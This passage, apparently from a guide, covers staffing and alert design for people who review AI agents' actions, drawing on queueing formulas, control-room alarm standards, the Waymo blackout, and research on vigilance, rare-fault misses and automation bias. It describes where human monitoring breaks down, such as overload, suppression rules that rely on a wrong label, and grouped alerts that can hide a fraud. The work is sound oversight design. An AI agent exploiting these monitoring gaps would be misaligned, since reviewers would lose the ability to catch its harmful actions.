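In the coding example, an average wait of 5 minutes reduces the fan-out from five agents to three (20 ÷ 10 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell meant the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many agents a person will manage.

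They tested the idea on 12 people, most of them with military or pilot training, who each supervised four simulated drones. Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest in the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In another version, the software pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. With three people per version, the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that giving busy reviewers a second problem to solve can distract them from reviewing.

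Even the corrected formula may overestimate how many agents a reviewer can supervise. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimated how many robots people managed. It distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its user believes it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further the real number of robots falls below the theoretical one. A reviewer who checks each agent every five minutes "just in case" can't supervise many, however reliable they are.

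### A ceiling near 70%

100% utilisation is unworkable, so planners need a lower limit. Research on supervising drones uses 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies, one of them co-written by Cummings, in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. They did not test the limit themselves, and they call utilisation a "gross measure" because it lumps different kinds of work together.

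The queue formula supports setting some limit on utilisation, but not 70% in particular. Again assuming 5-minute reviews, the average wait for a lone reviewer to start on an item is 7.5 minutes at 60% utilisation, 12 at 70%, 20 at 80% and 45 at 90%. For a team of four at 70%, it is less than 2 minutes. Any reason to prefer 70% for teams of every size must therefore come from how people perform under load, not from the length of the queue.

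The drone experiment also gives a reason to doubt that staying below 70% is enough. On average, a drone waited 35 seconds in the operator's queue, and the operator spent 82 seconds working on a problem. By far the longest delay, averaging 264 seconds, occurred when a drone needed attention and the operator hadn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell recorded this delay only when the operator wasn't doing anything else, so those minutes would be counted as spare capacity in a utilisation figure.

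A ceiling of 70% is therefore a reasonable first check on a rota, but keeping to it is weak evidence that the reviewers will catch problems. For a team of one or two, the time limit for intervention will often require a lower ceiling. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and measuring how long requests have waited, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the AI system. Control rooms also limit the rate of alarms per operator, since an alarm usually can't be left in a queue.

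### When many requests share a cause

Erlang C is valid only if requests arrive independently of one another. Suppose the desk with three reviewers receives 24 requests an hour over an eight-hour day, and a broken data feed adds another 24 at eleven o'clock. Utilisation for the day rises from 67% to 75%. If the extra requests were spread evenly over the day, the average wait would be less than 4 minutes. Because they arrive all at once, the last of them waits nearly 40 minutes, and the team needs about two hours to catch up.

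*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studied this problem for centres that support driverless cars remotely. The size of the batches affected performance more than the arrival rate did. The same may be true of requests that come in quick succession, and a team's hourly average doesn't show how large those bursts are.

On 20 December 2025, for example, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

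According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests began to rise far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall its cars.

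According to the filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and there were 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car can stop several times, and Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so accounts of more than 1,500 stalled cars misread the second figure. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it in the other cases.

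At least three Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The same event had filled both the queue of cars and the telephone queue. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that, from July 2026, a state law requires companies to connect such calls to a person within 30 seconds.

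Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, who helped write the revised fan-out formula, said the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* attributes the problem partly to definitions. He wants the engineering standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback, so that simply pausing in a traffic lane to wait for help wouldn't qualify.

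Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there use that information to cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert so managers can act sooner. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that Waymo's representative couldn't say how many people it had added.

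The remedy makes sense because hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same question. Once someone has confirmed that the power is out across a district, asking again at every junction adds little, although a person may still need to look at an unusual one. A review desk could likewise group requests with a common cause and let a reviewer decide once for the group. This saves a lot of time, but a single mistake then affects every request in the group.

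### What 43 cars per person leaves out

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for its 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. Whether that is too many depends on how often each car sends a request. Suppose, for illustration, that a car needs help once an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds. Forty-three cars would then keep one person busy for 14 minutes an hour, a utilisation of 24%. If a blackout made every car send ten requests an hour, the same person would have almost two and a half hours of work per hour, with the same number of cars.

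Driverless-vehicle companies keep their real request rates secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Aurora, a driverless truck company, said only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo wrote to the senator that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but treats the numbers as trade secrets.

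The ratio could be less alarming than it looks. According to the letter, a typical interaction lasts seconds, and the driving software resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers. Those requests may take little or no staff time, so counting requests alone would overstate the load.

Other details suggest the opposite. Waymo certifies its staff for particular tasks, so the 70 are not interchangeable. Only a specialised team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police, and Waymo doesn't disclose how large that team is. For a serious crash, the relevant number of people on duty is the size of that team, not 70. It is also impossible to tell from the worldwide total how many additional people Waymo can call in, or how soon.

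The ratio also leaves out what happens to a vehicle when nobody answers. Interiano states that an Aurora truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. An AI review desk could likewise start fewer agents when it is short of reviewers, which is easier to do before a queue has formed.

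### What the formulas ignore

Erlang C allows for many quick reviews and a few slow ones, but real review times can vary more than it assumes. If a lone reviewer gets 9 requests an hour that take an average of 5 minutes each, the formula gives an average wait of 15 minutes. The wait would be half as long if every review took exactly 5 minutes. But if nine requests in ten took 2 minutes and the tenth took 32, the average review would still take 5 minutes, yet the average wait would rise to about 32 minutes because requests that arrive behind a hard case have to wait for it. A team should record the spread of its review times as well as the average, and perhaps give the hard cases to someone else.

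Switching between tasks also takes time. Cummings and Mitchell describe how an operator who turns from one vehicle to another must rebuild a mental picture of the situation. They couldn't measure how long this takes, because mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood something. The delay may be short, but it matters when a reviewer is already busy. If each of the lone reviewer's requests takes one more minute, utilisation rises from 75% to 90% and the average wait rises from 15 minutes to 54.

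Interruptions reduce the time available for review. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes of every hour on the phone has 48 minutes left, so 45 minutes of review work would take up 94% of it. An interruption in the middle of a review probably delays the review by more than the interruption's length, since the reviewer may have to reread part of the request.

The formulas use one average review time for the whole shift, but a tired reviewer may work more slowly or check less. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night. Waymo encourages tired staff to log out and take a break, and its software immediately stops assigning them requests. That is sensible, but each break leaves fewer people to share the queue. If the busiest hour is also the most tiring, a staffing plan should assume that fewer people will be available in that hour.

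Another error comes from ignoring people who give up waiting and try again. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) examined call centres for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Erlang A, a common variant of Erlang's formula, allows for callers who hang up but assumes they never call back. Many do, so the formula can recommend up to 84% fewer staff than a model that includes repeat calls. AI agents can create the same problem if they resubmit requests that have timed out, because the duplicates add work to an already slow queue unless the software recognises them.

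The formulas also count every completed review as a success, even when the reviewer gives a wrong answer. Markey's office cites an official investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Reviewers can also shorten a queue by spending less time on each request. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) models the chance of a correct decision as an S-shaped curve that rises with the time spent on it. Spending a minute less can therefore reduce accuracy very little or a great deal, depending on where on the curve the reviewer stops. The two reviewers who faced 24 requests an hour could bring their utilisation down from 100% to 80% by spending 4 minutes on each instead of 5. The queue would then stop growing without limit, and the average wait would be about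 7 minutes. A dashboard that tracks only waiting times would show this improvement but not any loss of accuracy.

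## Alerts that a small team can handle

A team with a growing queue can add reviewers, but it can also check whether every alert deserves someone's attention. Control rooms had to start doing this when computers made alarms easy to add. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Alarm management practical guide* (2021), until the 1970s each alarm took up space on a panel and an engineer's time to specify, so somebody had to justify it. In modern software, an engineer can add one with a click. Someone who monitors AI agents can likewise write a new alert rule in a minute, and its alerts may take up hours of a reviewer's week.

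### An alarm needs a response

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets out the basic rule that every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out. A message that calls for no action therefore isn't an alarm.

EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the latest edition of a widely used British guide known as EEMUA 191, therefore separates alarms from events, prompts and "alerts". (The last word can cause confusion, because in that guide an alert ranks below an alarm, while at a review desk it usually means the same thing.)

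For the agent that pays invoices, "214 invoices paid overnight" belongs in a log, and a reminder to sign off the weekly total belongs on a to-do list. "Payment sent to a supplier whose bank details changed today" is a proper alert, because the reviewer can phone the supplier and recall the payment within 15 minutes. If the alert appears 12 minutes after the payment and she needs 7 minutes to investigate, she has a defined response but not enough time to carry it out. The designer then has to trigger the alert earlier or make the agent hold such payments.

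Even a well-designed alarm gives limited protection. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits an ordinary alarm and the operator's response to it with reducing a risk by a factor of 10 at most. If an agent would make 50 fraudulent payments a year without an alarm, a designer using the same limit would assume that at least five still get through.

### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

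On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* explains that a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet was closed. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The explosion came about five hours after the first disturbance and injured 26 people, none seriously.

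The staff had received large numbers of alarms throughout those five hours. The official investigation found that in the last 11 minutes the two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on. That is 125 per operator every ten minutes, or about one every five seconds. A third operator would have reduced the ten-minute figure to 83. The refinery would have needed 25 operators to bring it down to ten, so calling in more people could not have solved the problem.

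The alarms were one of several causes. HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The displays gave no overview of the process. A good overview might have shown that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. The operators at Texas City in 2005 couldn't easily see such an imbalance either.

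### From a written policy to change control

The first edition of EEMUA 191 appeared five years after the accident. In 2009 the International Society of Automation published ISA-18.2, a standard that organised the work into an "alarm management life cycle". IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is the international version.

The cycle starts with an "alarm philosophy", a document that states what counts as an alarm at the site, how to set priorities, who may change the settings and which alarm rates are acceptable. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) warns that sites without a clear philosophy tend to develop inconsistent names and priorities. A small review team could probably fit its own version on a page or two.

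Engineers then identify possible alarms, and a team that includes operators reviews them one by one in a step called rationalisation. The team records why each alarm exists, how the operator should respond and how long they have to do so, and removes any alarm it can't justify.

The team also gives each alarm a priority. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes the most common method, a grid that combines the severity of the consequences with the time available to respond. The standards suggest that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Operators use priorities to decide which of several alarms to deal with first, so priorities are of little use if most alarms are "high". In a 2016 dissertation on one company's alarms, Hills found that engineers had assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standard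 allows.

VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* attributes this inflation partly to engineers imagining that the operator fails, then the safety system fails, and then somebody else makes a mistake. Almost any alarm can end in disaster by that reasoning, so VanCamp recommends judging each one by its direct consequences. People designing alerts for AI agents can be tempted to reason the same way, since they can invent a path from nearly any odd file access to a catastrophic leak.

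After setting priorities, the site designs the alarms in detail, installs them, trains staff, and then operates and maintains the system day to day. It monitors its alarm rates and returns to the review stage if they are too high. Under change control, somebody has to approve and document any new, altered or deleted alarm, and periodic audits check whether people follow the rules.

A full review takes a lot of work, and three reviewers with a queue may never get to it. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing site can start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. This can help a great deal because, according to VanCamp, ten sources out of thousands produce about 80% of the alarms in many control systems. The Centre also recommends checking how many of the past month's or year's alarms would have remained under the proposed settings. A review team can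 do the same with its alert log before it changes anything.

### Where the benchmark rates come from

EEMUA 191 rates alarm systems by the number of alarms one operator receives in ten minutes, with one scale for normal running and another for the period after a major upset. The versions below are from *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005), which adds a category to each scale to fill a gap in the guide.

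| Situation | Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Under 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Normal running | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| Normal running | 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding |
| Normal running | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| Normal running | Over 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| First ten minutes after an upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
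| First ten minutes after an upset | 10 to 20 | Possibly hard to cope with |
| First ten minutes after an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First ten minutes after an upset | Over 100 | Excessive; operators will probably stop using the alarm system |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle them. VanCamp reports EEMUA's working definition, in which a flood begins when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes and lasts until fewer than five arrive in a ten-minute interval.

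These numbers are less exact than they look. VanCamp, who works for the control-system maker Emerson and sits on the ISA-18.2 committee, acknowledges that they rest largely on the experience of the companies that helped write the standards, and calls for more research. The IChemE Safety Centre gives a rough reason for the target of one alarm in ten minutes, saying that an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the process recover.

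The evidence for the flood limit is somewhat better. In an earlier study, Reising and two colleagues analysed videos of operators in simulator training and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. If alarms should fill no more than 80% of an operator's time, operators need about a minute per alarm (49 ÷ 0.8 = 61 seconds), so the limit is roughly ten alarms in ten minutes.

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, students using a pipeline simulator responded equally quickly to one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but more slowly to 20. In the second, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. At the highest rate, an alarm arrived every 20 seconds and took almost 26 seconds to handle, so low-priority alarms had to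 wait.

Two people involved in the research wrote the article, which calls the EEMUA and ISA limits conservative. It also notes that the participants had no other duties, whereas real operators have to run the plant. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), a journal article on a similar pipeline experiment, makes the more cautious recommendation of no more than one alarm a minute.

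An alarm system can also fail at a rate that looks tolerable. Operators at the Australian gas plants where the 1998 Longford explosion occurred routinely ignored alarms, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*. They received 300 to 400 a day, or an average of two to three every ten minutes, just above EEMUA's manageable range. The average may hide some very bad hours, but people also learn to ignore alarms that seldom matter.

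The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to calibrate the targets to their own situation, and a review desk should do so. Ten alarms at 49 seconds each take about 8 minutes to handle. If a reviewer takes 5 minutes to check an AI alert, two alerts in ten minutes are already more work than that. Defining a flood by the minutes of work that arrive therefore makes more sense for a review team than defining it by the number of alerts.

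### The study of 37 consoles

Reising and Montgomery studied whether real plants could meet EEMUA's targets. Members of the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, gave them alarm records from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. Each console covered the part of a plant that one operator normally runs.

The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. About a third averaged less than one, and another quarter were in the manageable range. These records included upsets, so the rates in normal operation were probably lower. But the companies found it easier to supply data for their better consoles, so the industry overall was probably doing worse.

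The results for peaks were much worse. Only two of the 37 consoles never had more than 20 alarms in a ten-minute period, and those two may not have had a major upset. Twenty-four had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies* also found that operators' actual workloads differed from the standards.

Reising and Montgomery also looked for what the better consoles had in common. Alarm rates were lower where a team had reviewed more of the alarms and where staff often checked which alarms were the most frequent. But rates were higher where staff checked the average rate more often, perhaps because managers watch a bad console more closely. Reising and Montgomery conclude that measuring the rate isn't enough unless someone then fixes the worst alarms. Their statistical model explained only about half of the variation between consoles.

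One site reviewed its alarms and then dealt with the most frequent ones every month. By the third year, alarms went off only about 6% as often as at the start, even though the site had configured more of them. The companies chose which success stories to tell, so this is not a typical result. But it shows that a site can add alarm rules and still interrupt its operators far less, provided that each rule rarely goes off without a reason.

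### Half the staff, twice the rate

The benchmarks are for one person, and each reviewer's alert rate depends on how many colleagues are on duty. Suppose a desk normally receives 24 alerts an hour, split equally among the reviewers on duty, and occasionally receives 24 within ten minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Alerts each in ten minutes, normally | Alerts each in ten minutes, during the burst |
|---|---|---|
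| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 24 |

If two of the four reviewers leave, each remaining reviewer's normal alert rate doubles, from EEMUA's target to the top of its manageable range. The burst also becomes a flood by the control-room definition, even though the software produces the same alerts.

A monthly report can easily miss a rise in the number of alarms each operator handles. IEC 62682 measures the average rate per operator console, which works as long as each console has its own operator. If one operator covers two consoles at night, the report still shows one alarm every ten minutes at each, but the operator gets two in that time. Monitoring software for a review desk should instead divide the alerts in each hour by the number of people logged in and free to respond.

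VanCamp notes that a correct calculation of an operator's alarm load counts only the alarms presented to that operator. If every alert sounds on every screen, each of the four reviewers hears all 24 an hour. Adding reviewers reduces the interruptions each one gets only if the software assigns each alert to one person and silences it for the others.

### Why most alerts are false

Rare harm creates a further problem, even with good detection software. Suppose an organisation's AI agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of these are harmful. The software detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

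- 9 real alerts (10 × 90%)
- about 100 false alerts (9,990 × 1%)

The software raises about 109 alerts a day, and only 8% of them are real because the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is low. The software correctly clears 99% of harmless actions, but there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one. Reviewers have to examine about 11 false alerts for every real one, and one harmful action a day still triggers no alert.

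If each alert takes 10 minutes, the day's alerts take 18 hours. With one reviewer on duty around the clock, the rate is 0.76 alerts every ten minutes, which falls into EEMUA's best category. But the reviewer's utilisation is 76%, above the 70% ceiling from the drone research. If all the alerts arrive in an eight-hour working day, two reviewers can't finish them, and three would again have a utilisation of 76%.

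The false alarm rate affects this workload far more than the detection rate does. Halving it to 0.5% would leave 59 alerts and less than 10 hours of work. Improving detection from 90% to 99% would add only about one alert a day.

Usually, though, a stricter setting reduces false alarms but also misses more harmful actions. Suppose it flags only 0.1% of harmless actions but also only 70% of harmful ones. The team then gets 17 alerts a day, 7 of them real, and can check them all in under three hours. A team with 12 hours of review time would find all 7. On the original setting, it could check only 72 of the 109 alerts and would find about 6 harmful actions if it picked alerts at random. A team with 18 hours could find 9 on the original setting, so it would do better to keep it. The best setting therefore depends on the number of reviewers, even in this simple example, where they judge every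 alert correctly and all harmful actions are equally bad.

### Reducing alerts without hiding a real one

Meeting the EEMUA 191 recommendations may require a tenfold reduction in alarms, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016). Companies struggle to make this reduction while preserving operators' situation awareness, which is their understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Each of the usual methods for reducing alarms can hide something the operator needed to see.

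A desk can group alerts by cause, just as it can group review requests. In VanCamp's example, a pump that stops unexpectedly sets off three alarms, for the pump, low flow and low pressure, when the operator needs only one. Similarly, if a supplier's new invoice format makes 60 payments look suspicious, the software can combine them into a single alert.

But one of the 60 may be a fraud that happened to arrive the same morning. The grouped alert should show how many items it contains and separate any that differ in an important way, such as a new bank account or an unusually large amount. If the software has only inferred the cause, the reviewer should be able to see why it grouped the items and to split them up.

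Delays and deadbands deal with alarms that switch on and off repeatedly. With a delay, the alarm sounds only if the condition has lasted for a set time. A deadband keeps the alarm active until the value moves back past the threshold by a set margin. For example, an alert could start when an agent spends more than €5,000 an hour and clear only when spending falls below €4,500. Spending that hovers around €5,000 would then cause one alert instead of repeated alerts.

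Delaying an alert uses up part of the time a reviewer has to intervene, so a two-minute delay may be reasonable when she has an hour to act but not when she has five minutes. Delays are also unsuitable for single actions that can't be undone. An agent can delete a folder in a second, so a rule that waits for the problem to persist would never trigger.

Shelving lets an operator hide a nuisance alarm temporarily. A reviewer who knows that a data feed is under repair might shelve its alerts for an hour. The IChemE Safety Centre's definition of shelving includes a control, such as a time limit, that brings the alarm back. Without such a control, a reviewer could shelve an alert at the end of the day and leave the night reviewer unaware of it. IEC 62682 covers records of shelved alarms and a check at shift change. The time limit matters even more for a lone reviewer, who has no colleague to notice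 a forgotten alert.

Suppression by operating state hides alarms that would be meaningless at the time, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that the operator has switched off. NIH also describes flood suppression, which temporarily hides the expected alarms after a unit shuts down and shows only the most relevant ones. Hills estimated that targeted suppression could cut alarm rates by 30%. A review team could use suppression by operating state to silence spending alerts while an agent runs in a test environment with pretend money.

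Suppressing alerts based on a system's state is risky if the software has the state wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, so any suppression rule that used that reading would have relied on an error. Similarly, if someone labels an agent "test" but leaves it connected to the live payment system, a rule that suppresses spending alerts for test agents would hide real spending. The rule should check something harder to get wrong than a label, such as whether the bank connection is blocked.

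Reviewers should still be able to find whatever the software has hidden. *Principles for alarm systems design* uses "filtering" for the more drastic step of making an alarm unavailable to the operator everywhere in the system. That may be acceptable for electrical noise, but hardly for an alert about possible fraud. IEC 62682 provides for separate displays of shelved and suppressed alarms, and for monitoring of unauthorised suppression.

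*Principles for alarm systems design* also describes "key alarms", which remain visible and usable during an overload and must include every important safety alarm. A review desk could reserve a small part of the screen for a few such alerts, for instance when an agent gains a new permission or fails to respond to the stop button. These alerts should not be grouped, delayed or shelved.

Before adopting new alert settings, a team can test them on past incidents as well as last month's false alerts. If the alert that exposed a real fraud last year no longer appears, or appears too late to recall the payment, the team has cut too many alerts.

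## How reviewers miss errors

The right person can see an alert in time and still miss the problem. Suppose the night reviewer of the invoice agent fails to stop a payment to a fraudster. She may have had thirty other items waiting and given this one ten seconds. It may have been the first event in four hours, and her attention had drifted. She may have checked hundreds of payments that month without finding a fraud and stopped expecting one. Or the agent may have marked the supplier as verified, and she believed it.

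Researchers study these failures separately, as overload, the vigilance decrement, the low-prevalence effect and automation bias, but all four appear in the log as the same approval. A second reviewer would probably have helped with overload, but this is much less certain for the other three.

### Overload

People who are short of time check less and don't always notice. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Another said they might not realise they were doing it when really busy. An overloaded team may therefore tell its manager, sincerely but wrongly, that it is still reviewing properly. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

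Some people stop reviewing when they are overloaded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions went through automatically, in some cases because users had turned off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the study covers only reported problems, it doesn't show how risky skipping review is for a typical user.

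Much of this evidence is self-reported. It fits the older drone research, in which operators did worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, but it doesn't show how many more errors a reviewer misses for each extra request.

### Quiet watches

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people on long watches missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This tendency to miss more rare signals as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists air traffic control, nuclear plants, security cameras and baggage screening among the settings where researchers have found it.

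Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute through 75 years of experiments, most of which rely on signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each item makes the reviewer more or less suspicious, and that faulty items make her more suspicious on average. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages for faulty and sound items, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) reflects how suspicious she must be before she acts. Researchers calculate both from the share of faults she catches (hits) and the share of sound items she wrongly stops (false alarms):

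d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a reviewer gets worse at telling good items from bad, d′ falls. If she becomes more reluctant to flag items, c rises, and she has fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that people keeping watch became more reluctant to report a signal over time, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported that they became less sensitive, meaning less able to tell signals from other items. Raja Parasuraman later found that sensitivity fell only when items arrived quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in a much wider range of tasks. Thomson and colleagues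 then argued that many modern tasks produce almost no false alarms from the start, so the false alarm rate has little room to fall and growing reluctance shows up as lost sensitivity in the calculation.

A third possibility is that people stop paying attention for a while. A daydreaming person has no hits and no false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a change in sensitivity (d′) and response criterion (c). When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses and no longer found evidence of falling sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers every case.

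The right fix depends on why reviewers miss errors. A clearer display may help a reviewer who is losing the ability to tell good items from bad, but not one who has stopped looking at the display.

### Faults that almost never appear

In many vigilance experiments, the signal vanishes if nobody notices it, whereas a review request stays on the screen until someone decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for medical scans. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that rarity causes misses even when people can look for as long as they like. Their volunteers searched pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage and missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

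Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the 14 radiologists who read the cases missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

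The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. With the formulas above, c is 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report a cancer when cancers were rare. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.4 against 1.8), but with only 50 cancers that difference could be due to chance. Rarity was not the only difference between the settings, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

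Most later studies found the same general pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while sensitivity didn't change reliably. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

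Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared at rates of 10% and 50%. The two explanations are partly compatible, because lapses of attention can look like a change of criterion. Haste may also contribute. In some simple laboratory searches, people caught their own misses when they could correct their last answer, but allowing corrections didn't solve the problem with realistic luggage images.

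The rarity of each kind of fault matters, as well as the overall fault rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who catches duplicate invoices every week may still miss the rare case where a criminal has changed a supplier's bank details.

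This gives a team a reason to filter items even when it has time to read everything. In the earlier example of alert software, 0.1% of the agents' actions were harmful, but about 8% of the alerts were for harmful actions. Someone who reads the alerts sees harmful actions about 80 times as often as someone who samples the agents' actions at random. But 8% is still low by the standards of this research.

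### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by paying a supplier because the agent wrongly marked the supplier as verified. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

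In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked this bias to complacency, or insufficient monitoring of automation. They attributed both mainly to where people direct their attention. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for that attention, and both problems affected experts as well as beginners. On this view, overload makes automation bias worse because reviewers with no time to check a system's output have little choice but to trust it.

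*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
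|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measured trust in supposed AI advice, not the performance of a real product. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another study, of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced participants' accuracy to below what they achieved unaided.

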